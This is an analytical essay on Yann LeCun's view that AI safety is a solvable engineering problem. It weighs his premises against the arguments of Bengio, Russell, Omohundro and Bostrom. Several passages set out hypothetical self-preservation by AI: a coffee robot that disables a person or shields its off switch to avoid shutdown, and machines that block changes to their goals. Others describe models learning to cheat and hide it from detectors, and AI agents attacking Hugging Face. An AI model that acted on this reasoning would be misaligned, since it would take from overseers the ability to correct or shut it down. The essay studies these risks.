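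His own timeline for human-level AI is harder to follow, because he rarely gives dates. In January 2024 he told TIME it was "not just around the corner", and that researchers were still very far from even the intelligence of a cat. In July 2025 he sounded more hopeful, saying that machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain "possibly within the next decade". But he also said that getting on "a good path" to human-level intelligence would take at least five years, and probably longer, since such work is almost always harder than people think. Digital Watch summarized this as human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, but his five-year minimum was only for getting on a good path.

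In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that researchers had a long history of being too optimistic about when machines would overtake people. Capacity understood him to mean that human-level AI wasn't coming any time soon. So his expected date probably moved closer between 2024 and 2025, and he then became a little more cautious. His statements are too vague to support a more detailed account.

He also uses the word "engineering" for only part of the task. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google in the journal *Daedalus*, he called superintelligence "still a scientific question". He thought answering it would take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that more computing power and more engineers would not answer it. This is compatible with what he said in 2023 if scientists first discover how to build such a machine and engineers then make it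 safe. But it means that calling the problem "engineering" is partly a forecast. The people who made jet engines reliable were working on an engine that existed, while LeCun expects future breakthroughs to lead to a machine that engineers can control with careful design and testing.

### The argument in five premises

LeCun's remarks add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Current LLMs will not become superintelligent.
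2. Intelligence brings no wish to dominate.
3. Engineers can build guardrails into a new design.
4. Safety will improve through gradual development and testing.
5. Well-meaning builders will outmatch bad ones.

He is confident that there is no danger today mainly because of the premise about LLMs. An LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the question is, and LeCun thinks it understands too little of the physical world to plan well in it. In Seoul he said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. If he is right, this premise is enough to rule out a takeover this year without the other four. To prevent lesser harms, he relies on ordinary precautions, such as training LLMs not to give dangerous answers and building better sandboxes.

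The same premise doesn't rule out later danger, because LeCun expects other kinds of AI to overtake people. He told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He also said in July 2025 that "something will get there", but that people would no longer be able to call it an LLM. The premise therefore depends partly on what counts as an LLM. Some current systems have an LLM produce many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, and LeCun says these are no longer pure LLMs. So a descendant of today's systems could become dangerous without proving him wrong about LLMs.

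LeCun argues that a machine, current or future, would have a drive to dominate only if somebody built it in, which he thinks would be stupid and commercially useless. He told TIME that the drive comes from evolution, and that humans have it because they are a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are smart, he said, but they live mostly alone and have no use for it. In the *Daedalus* conversation, he compared future AI systems to PhD students who may be better than their adviser at solving individual problems. One difference, he said, is that PhD students are supposed to become independent eventually, while with AI "we will still be their boss".

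Even if intelligence brings no wish to dominate, a person could still give a machine that goal. When TIME raised this possibility, LeCun replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." In his view, smarter, well-behaved systems would take down the bad ones, much as police and armies deal with violent people. He also argued that sharing AI openly speeds up progress, so "the bad guys always trail behind". His argument about dominance mainly addresses machines that rebel, so he needs the one about well-meaning builders to address people who misuse them.

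The other two premises are about AI that doesn't exist yet. LeCun wants engineers to hard-wire a system's objectives so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He said choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and easier than others have made it sound. Today's LLMs don't work this way, so this premise doesn't explain why the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a serious threat.

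His case for gradual testing depends on progress being slow enough for people to learn from mistakes. He calls it "preposterous" to imagine that someone will switch on a giant computer and lose control of the world a minute later. In Seoul he said that AI improves step by step in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system won't suddenly appear. He also doubts that a small group could surprise everyone, and told Manyika that ten people working in secret could not solve a problem that needs the whole scientific community.

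If LeCun is wrong about LLMs, his case on design and testing is weaker too. If LLMs can't become superintelligent, the first superintelligent system will have a new design, and engineers can build guardrails into it from the start. If LLMs or their close descendants can become superintelligent, superintelligence may arrive without those guardrails, and perhaps before much testing. His claim about dominance doesn't depend on LLMs in this way. If no machine will resist correction unless someone builds it to, that is also true of a superintelligent LLM. Much of the dispute is about whether he can justify that claim, which is stronger than saying that machines won't want to dominate. A machine with no wish to dominate might still resist correction in order to finish a task.

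### Three meanings of "solvable"

People who call AI safety solvable may mean any of three things.

*Solvable in principle* means that a safe design is possible and that people could find it. LeCun's premise about guardrails supports this claim, as does his 2024 remark that the question is whether AI can go right, not whether it can go wrong. One workable design would be enough to prove the claim, however many bad designs there are.

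*Solved before it is needed* adds a deadline, because a safe design may be useless if it arrives five years after the first dangerous system. LeCun expects a safe design to arrive in time because he thinks LLMs will stall and later systems will improve gradually. In his remark about not building unsafe machines, he also assumes that people will notice the danger and stop in time.

*Applied by everyone who builds such systems* means no company, army or criminal group builds the dangerous version, either to save money or because it wants a dangerous system. LeCun doesn't promise this. He expects some people to build bad AI and better AI to defeat it, which could be enough if defence is about as easy as attack. But if one unsafe system can do irreversible damage before anyone responds, nearly everyone has to use the safe design.

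All three have to be true for safety research to remove the threat. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the problem is solvable in principle, an 80% chance that researchers then solve it in time, and an 80% chance that everyone then applies the solution. These numbers are invented, but each would count as optimistic. Together they give a 58% chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) that safety research removes the threat. This person's P(doom) would be lower than the remaining 42%, because an unsafe system might never be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or people might contain it.

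LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the gap between these meanings. He says the attack was totally preventable, so the problem was solvable in principle, but OpenAI didn't have a secure enough sandbox when it needed one. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. These are some of the best-funded companies in the world, and they had strong reasons to be careful. If they failed to apply a fix that already existed, they might also fail to apply a harder one. LeCun could reply that engineers learn from such failures, as they did from air crashes. That is a reasonable defence as long as people can recover from every failure.

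### Bengio's optimism and alarm

In 2023 LeCun told TIME that researchers such as Hinton and Bengio could not imagine how to make superintelligent systems safe. Bengio later said much the same of himself, recalling that at the time he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

By January 2026, Bengio had an idea for a possible fix, AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own, and had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. He told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, and that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He thought this could be done in "a reasonable number of years", perhaps soon enough to prevent the worst. He conceded that few of the researchers who focus on catastrophic risk shared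 his confidence.

Bengio was worried about more than the lack of a technical solution, since finding one did not calm him. In the same interview he said that a technical solution would not be enough, because someone could take a safe method and make it "a tool of domination". LawZero had just appointed a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the head of a peace institute, partly to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported that Bengio was still warning in May of possible extinction within ten years.

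In November 2026 Bengio called for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI. He told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that the Hugging Face attack and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led him to expect things to go wrong sooner than he had thought. LawZero had changed its research programme to seek results that could matter sooner. It wanted to show that developers could train AI without teaching it to cheat and hide the cheating.

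Bengio compared present training methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early while using speed detectors to make them obey the limit. Drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and very clever drivers might tamper with them. He thought a different kind of training could produce a driver who obeys the limit everywhere. He had not given up on a technical solution but had become less sure it would arrive in time. He also told CBS News that solving alignment would still leave people free to use very powerful AI against each other.

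Bengio and LeCun therefore agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both think a safe design is possible, and both lead organisations trying to build alternatives to today's standard systems. But LeCun thinks those standard systems will stall well short of superintelligence, so he sees no deadline for finding a safe design, and he fears that a slowdown would let bad actors catch up. Bengio thinks the same systems are already moving towards something nobody knows how to control, and that a slowdown would give researchers time to finish a safe alternative. LeCun's rule from 2023, that people don't build what they realise is unsafe, would also be a reason to stop if he agreed with Bengio about where today's systems are heading.

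## Whether today's AI leads to superintelligence

LeCun's first premise is that LLMs will not become superintelligent. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that an LLM is an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. In April 2026, according to Brown University, he told an audience that an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS".

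LeCun gives four reasons for doubting that LLMs will lead to superintelligence: they lack a good model of the physical world, they plan badly, they learn from text whereas a child learns mostly from the senses, and their errors accumulate.

### Text, video and planning

An LLM predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. This works because the vocabulary is finite. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that the same method fails for video, because nobody knows how to give a probability to every possible next frame. A system that has to predict every pixel uses its capacity on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Developers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but he says it "doesn't work that well". He thinks a machine has to predict in more abstract terms, as astronomers do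 when they forecast a planet's path without tracking its weather.

LeCun has a related complaint about planning. Someone with a good model of the world can try out actions in their head and choose the one that leads where they want to go. He says a pure LLM does no such search and only writes one word after another. Systems that generate several answers and pick the best do search, but he calls their method very primitive. He also thinks they should search among possible states of the world instead of strings of words.

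His best-known calculation compares an LLM's training data with what a child sees. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, used these figures:

- An LLM trains on about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.
- A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so the child receives 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million bytes, or about 1.1 × 10^15.

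The child has therefore received more than 50 times as much data as the LLM. (The transcript in TIME has 60,000 hours in the multiplication, but his total only works with 16,000.)

LeCun has since changed the figures. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report, says he used 2 million bytes a second for the child's vision, a tenth of the earlier rate, and 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each for the LLM. That gives the child about 100 trillion bytes and the LLM about 60 trillion. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says only that a four-year-old has seen "as much data as the biggest LLM". He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, but the new figures no longer show that LLMs get far less data than children.

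Counting bytes is also a poor way to measure learning. At the 2024 rate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns very little. LeCun's own theory is that most of the detail in video is useless for prediction. He also notes in his slides that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so a developer could easily show a machine more video than any child has seen. LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim that AI lacks a method for learning from video as efficiently as a child does.

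TIME's interviewer objected that text contains the recorded history of human knowledge, while a small child's vision mostly teaches it basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is never written down, because people learn it before they can talk. Developers may not be able to make up for this gap with more text. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that developers could run out of new text between 2026 and 2032.

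### Whether errors accumulate

LeCun's fourth reason is that small chances of error compound over many steps. Suppose a system has to get every step of a task right, and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is about 0.7%. In LeCun's version, each step is a token, and 500 tokens is only about a page of writing.

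In his Harvard slides, LeCun concludes that LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an earlier thread, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training could make errors rarer but said it could never eliminate the problem. In September 2025 he was still calling LLMs doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

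The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't limit how long a task can be. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to show that a model can complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time, where p is the chance of getting one step right. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the task a model can complete ten times longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of software task the best models could complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months, and this effect may help explain why.

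The calculation also assumes that the system never corrects itself and that errors are independent, meaning that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever came before. LeCun acknowledged the independence assumption in at least one talk by adding the words "assuming independence of errors", as MCnad reports in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*.

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether a model's errors at different steps are independent. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time.

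To find out why, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes there were in a model's history, the more likely it was to make another, and using a bigger model didn't help. For these models, errors are therefore not independent, and they accumulate faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model completed 432. If every step had the same chance of error, a model that completed 2,100 steps half the time would make about one mistake every 3,000 steps.

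Other evidence suggests that LeCun's formula is too pessimistic about ordinary writing. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens matter much to whether a long text stays on track, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry almost none, the chance of success is about 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 carry that risk. Arbuzov and colleagues drew this account from other people's studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in it on one benchmark.

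The assumption about self-correction is the weaker of the two. An LLM can't normally delete a token it has already written, but it can write that the last line was wrong and try again. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made this point about models that reason in writing, which can reach a wrong answer halfway through and still finish with the right one. LeCun's formula counts that as a failure. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that goes back over recent tokens and replaces some of them. It requires only light extra training of an existing model, not a major redesign.

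Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small LLM, asked for the same move several times, and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead. The system completed the puzzle without an error. To see how voting helps, suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, votes err independently, and an answer needs a lead of four. The wrong move then wins about once in 100 million times, so the chance of a perfect run is about 99%.

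This doesn't show that an LLM can run a company for a year. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step, and a model that lacks a crucial fact may give the same wrong answer every time. LeCun could also say that an LLM combined with a voting program is no longer a pure LLM.

Researchers still worry about early mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls a model's inability to take back an early error its main structural weakness, and proposes a way to erase and rewrite whole segments. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that accumulating errors explain only how a model might fail to carry out a plan. A model might also never learn to plan, which the formula doesn't cover.

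LeCun's alternative, a world model, also makes small mistakes, and the blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* argues that these would add up as the model predicted further ahead. A robot can catch mistakes by looking at the world after each action and planning again, but an LLM agent can also catch them by running its code and reading the error message. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but says it matters only if it describes the systems people run. The algebra mostly doesn't describe the best systems of 2025 and 2026.

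### LeCun's predictions and what followed

LeCun has also made claims about what LLMs can't do, and some of them are specific enough to check.

| Claim | When and where | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Lex Fridman's podcast, January 2022 | By 2023, chatbots could answer this kind of question |
| LLMs "can't really reason" | TIME, January 2024 | Developers released models that reason in writing for thousands of steps |
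| They are not good at "reasoning, planning, math" | Harvard slides, March 2024 | An LLM reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| They are not good at using tools, such as search engines and calculators | Harvard slides, March 2024 | Agents now search the web and run code routinely |
| They are not good at giving factual and consistent answers | Harvard slides, March 2024 | Models still state false things with confidence |

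Some of these claims are easier to defend in context. The Harvard list described the LLMs of early 2024, and LeCun didn't say there that they would never learn mathematics. He might also exclude some later successes if he doesn't consider the systems behind them pure LLMs. But the claim about tools was doubtful even then, because ChatGPT could already search the web and run code in 2023.

LeCun's prediction about the table was wrong. He thought no text explained something so obvious. But people constantly write about spilled drinks and bumped tables, and a model can apparently infer the rule from these descriptions even though they don't state it. Some later models may also have been trained on discussions of his example.

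Unfamiliar puzzles are a better test of whether LLMs only repeat what they have read. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which a system has to work out a new rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, scored 5%. In December 2024, eleven months after LeCun's TIME interview, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. François Chollet, who created the test, didn't think this made o3 an AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

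The most striking result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He said Claude had worked out crucial steps and near the end "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. They wrote the proof in Lean, software that checks every step. Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is actually the Riemann Hypothesis, so people have to. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reported that two independent groups had "full confidence" in the proof, but that it faced further scrutiny.

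If the proof holds up, it will be hard to describe the system behind it as mostly a giant memory, which is roughly how LeCun described LLMs in the podcast that Xataka reports. But he can defend the exception he later made for mathematics and software. He told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts and learn from them without a human judge. Most questions in business or politics can't be checked this way.

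The exception weakens his case on safety. A computer can also check whether a hacking attempt has worked. If LLMs become very good at tasks where a machine can check the results, they may become very good at hacking, which Carlsmith listed as a source of real power.

### Cars, robots and the physical world

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on X, in a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that there were still no "level-5" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an 8-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

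LeCun thinks that tests of mathematics and programming measure skill with symbols, and that understanding the physical world is a different ability. In July 2026, he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

People who replied to him on X objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo's taxis do so in several American cities, but only in areas the company has prepared for, so they are not level 5. LeCun made the same comparison in 2024 and said such cars "cheat", according to *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024). He is concerned with how a machine learns to drive, and one that needs detailed maps and billions of hours of data hasn't learned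 the way a teenager does.

Results in robotics partly support his view. In June 2025 Meta, where he then worked, released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After only about 62 hours of extra training on recordings of a robot arm, it could control arms in rooms absent from its training data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This suggests that a machine can learn useful physics from video and then need very little extra training to act on it. Moving a cup is still far simpler than clearing a dinner table, which LeCun says any 10-year-old can learn in one go.

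But companies have also used language models, which LeCun calls an off-ramp, to control robots. In March 2025 Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics, a language model trained on text and images and then adapted to control robot arms. It could fold paper and pack a lunch box. Google DeepMind had added a lot of robot data, so LeCun can fairly say that text alone wasn't enough. But "completely useless" is too strong if the same model can become a large part of a working robot.

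Nobody has yet built a household robot that matches a child, so LeCun's main observation about the physical world stands. How much it matters for existential risk depends on the route to catastrophe. An AI that designs a pathogen for a terrorist doesn't need a robot, because the terrorist can do the physical work. An AI trying to take power for itself could steal money and pay people to do physical work, at least for a while. To survive without humans, it would need machines that could run mines, power stations and factories. Clumsy robots would also slow the gradual loss of human influence, because firms would still need people for physical jobs.

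### What Hinton and LeCun mean by understanding

Hinton thinks LLMs already understand what they read. In an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he argued that a system has to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately. He demonstrated with a riddle about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones didn't. Hinton thinks a model has to represent what the words mean and how those meanings fit together to get such answers right reliably, because matching phrases isn't enough. He thinks human brains do something similar.

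LeCun thinks the fluency of LLMs hides how little they understand. In his Harvard slides, he says they have only "limited knowledge of the underlying reality". At Columbia University in October 2024, he said existing systems understood the world less well than a house cat does. A cat can judge a jump onto a shelf it has never seen, which takes knowledge that the cat can't put into words and nobody has written down.

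Hinton and LeCun partly mean different things by "understanding". Hinton mostly means grasping the content of a sentence and reasoning from it, while LeCun means being able to predict the results of acting in the world. Someone who had read everything about swimming but had never been in water would understand it in Hinton's sense but not in LeCun's.

Experts also disagree on the factual question of whether learning to predict text can give a machine a model of what the text describes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network changed its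 predicted moves to match.

This supports Hinton, because the network had learned more than which moves tend to follow which. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and a list of moves describes the game completely, while no amount of text could do that for a kitchen. Both men could therefore be right about different subjects, since LLMs may learn rich models of mathematics, software and much of human society, which people have described in enormous detail, but only a rough model of how a wet plate slips. That would still be worrying, because someone with a deep understanding of software and people could gain a lot of power.

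### Whether a distant danger can wait

In September 2026 LeCun told students in Paris that LLMs were too limited to endanger humanity. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) observes that he therefore disagrees with Amodei about the technology itself, before the question of risk arises. If LLMs can't lead to superintelligence, a warning based on their progress is mistaken.

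Even if today's AI can't lead to superintelligence, superintelligence isn't necessarily far off, because LeCun is working on another design that might lead to it. His company had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University, and progress in its research would leave less time to prepare.

Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that even a distant danger may need work now, because the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work, since nobody could be sure how long deflecting it would take. Likewise, if superintelligence is 20 years away and making it safe takes 25, work that starts now will finish five years too late.

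LeCun answers that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how to design it, which is the point of his comparison with jet engines. This argument exposes a weakness in Russell's asteroid analogy. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and weight decades ahead, so engineers know what they have to deflect, but nobody knows how a superintelligent machine will be built. Early safety work could easily go to waste, and many safety researchers imagined quite different machines before LLMs arrived.

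Russell's reply to Andrew Ng fits this case better. Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had said that worrying about dangerous AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell said the situation was more like preparing to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Companies are spending huge sums to build superintelligence, and they can reasonably ask how to make it safe before anyone has built it.

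LeCun's own work also shows that some preparation is possible. His Harvard slides list requirements for a future intelligent machine, including that it be "controllable & safe" by design, although he said at the same lecture that major advances were still missing. Other people can also specify safety requirements for a machine that doesn't exist yet. His objection is strongest against detailed fixes for an unknown design. It doesn't apply to better sandboxes, ways to detect when a model behaves differently under test, or laws that let a government stop a dangerous release, because these would be useful with almost any design. Laws in particular can take years to pass.

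## Whether an intelligent machine would seek power

LeCun's second premise, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, applies to any design that leads to superintelligence. Many of his critics accept this but still expect machines to resist people.

### The argument from evolution

LeCun's fullest argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. It describes intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which gave even very simple organisms an instinct to survive. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people tend to think the two go together. Zador and LeCun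 compare intelligence to horns, which are useful to an animal but don't make it want to rule. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they see no reason for these systems to have a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes from it.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, although competing males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun similarly told TIME that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent.

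These examples refute the claim that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, but they don't show that an intelligent machine would be harmless to people. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people who had no wish to dominate them cleared their forests for timber and palm oil.

Bostrom, who is much more worried about AI than LeCun is, also separates intelligence from goals. In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. LeCun is reassured that a brilliant machine therefore need not want power, while Bostrom worries that it need not care about people.

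### Self-preservation without an instinct

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. A robot whose only goal was to win at chess would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't win while off, and to take over other computers, since more computing power would help it play better. Omohundro expected advanced AI systems of any design to have such "drives" unless their builders explicitly counteracted them.

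Bostrom's 2012 paper turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. In his version, some intermediate, or instrumental, goals would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the five kinds that Bostrom named:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals from changing
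- cognitive enhancement, or becoming more intelligent
- technological perfection, or getting better tools
- resource acquisition

Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 point if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else affects its score. It will succeed unless a person nearby switches it off on the way, and there is a 1% chance of that. If the robot ignores the person, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the person first without risking the delivery, its expected score is 1. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the person, and it would do the same if the chance of shutdown were one in a million.

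The coffee robot protects itself only because it can't deliver coffee while it is off. Nobody gave it a fear of death or a dislike of people. The example shows why a robot might resist being shut down, but not that it would want to rule the world. It also assumes that the robot is scored only on delivering coffee.

### The 2019 exchange

Russell had already told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", because any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. When LeCun shared the Scientific American essay on Facebook, he and Russell argued in the comments, and Zador and Bengio joined in. A webpage titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

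The exchange began when a commenter, Elliot Olds, said LeCun had never directly addressed the argument about instrumental goals. Olds gave the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and resists shutdown because shutdown would reduce its earnings. Russell added the example of the coffee robot and called the result "a simple mathematical observation". Bengio then asked LeCun to respond.

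LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
3. Competent builders would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine did something they hadn't foreseen.
4. Even the most intelligent machine is open to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person.
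5. A second machine, specialised in neutralising the first, would win if it had similar computing resources.

The first answer works for a single cup of coffee, but not for Olds's trading system, which can always make more money, or for a robot that must keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely. LeCun's other answers accept that the subgoal could arise, but he thinks people can outweigh it, remove it or defeat the machine that has it.

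Zador questioned whether disabling the human would be the best plan. He argued that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that if it were powerful enough to withstand that, it would have many other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that disabling the human was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it. He added that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

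LeCun answered that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent the behaviour. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but ignores that manufacturers fit brakes. In the example above, engineers could subtract 100 points for harming a person. Disabling the person would then score −99, so the robot would leave them alone. But the penalty doesn't cover Zador's force field, which protects the switch without hurting anyone and still scores 1. Engineers could penalise that too, but they would then have to anticipate the next method before the robot found it.

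LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. I don't find this convincing. Dominating others may do little to help an orangutan find fruit, so the fact that orangutans don't try doesn't show that useful subgoals are weak. Many people spend 40 hours a week earning money, though they have no evolved instinct to do so.

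Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a machine that wasn't aligned with human values. Russell said people did so all the time, because the usual way to build AI was to choose a fixed objective and optimise it. His example was social media systems that select posts to get as many clicks as possible. He thought researchers had no hope of working out the right objective in advance. He favours a different method, which makes the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids interfering with things whose value it doesn't know.

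LeCun replied that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He saw this as ordinary maintenance. Societies use laws to correct people and companies, and he thought machines would be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. Russell thought the example proved his point, because Facebook's engineers had given a system with enormous influence the wrong objective.

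By the end of the thread, they disagreed about less than it had first seemed. LeCun listed several points he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that people "somehow" could not change.

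Goal-content integrity, from Bostrom's list, explains how that could happen. If engineers changed the coffee robot's goal to making tea, it would fetch less coffee, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bengio made a similar point when he suggested that future systems might foil people's attempts to set the systems' objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives instead. Bengio pointed out that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased. He also warned that mistakes would do more harm and leave people less time to react as AI systems and the organisations using them gained power.

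Bengio was much less alarmed in 2019 than he is now. He told another commenter that such machines were "not for tomorrow" and that researchers already had ideas that might lead to solutions. LeCun also pointed to the limits of the technology, saying that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. That is much harder to claim now that there are AI agents.

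Alexander Turner, a researcher who later reviewed the thread on his website, TurnTrout, often agreed with Russell and Bengio but warned that the thread might confuse newcomers. Russell had shown that seeking power could be a machine's best strategy, and LeCun had shown that it need not be. Turner thought the participants should have argued about how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given what they believed about the machine's likely objective.

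### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, cite LeCun and Zador's essay among works suggesting that people fear power-seeking AI because they imagine machines as human. The team investigated whether power-seeking would appear in pure mathematics, with no human psychology involved.

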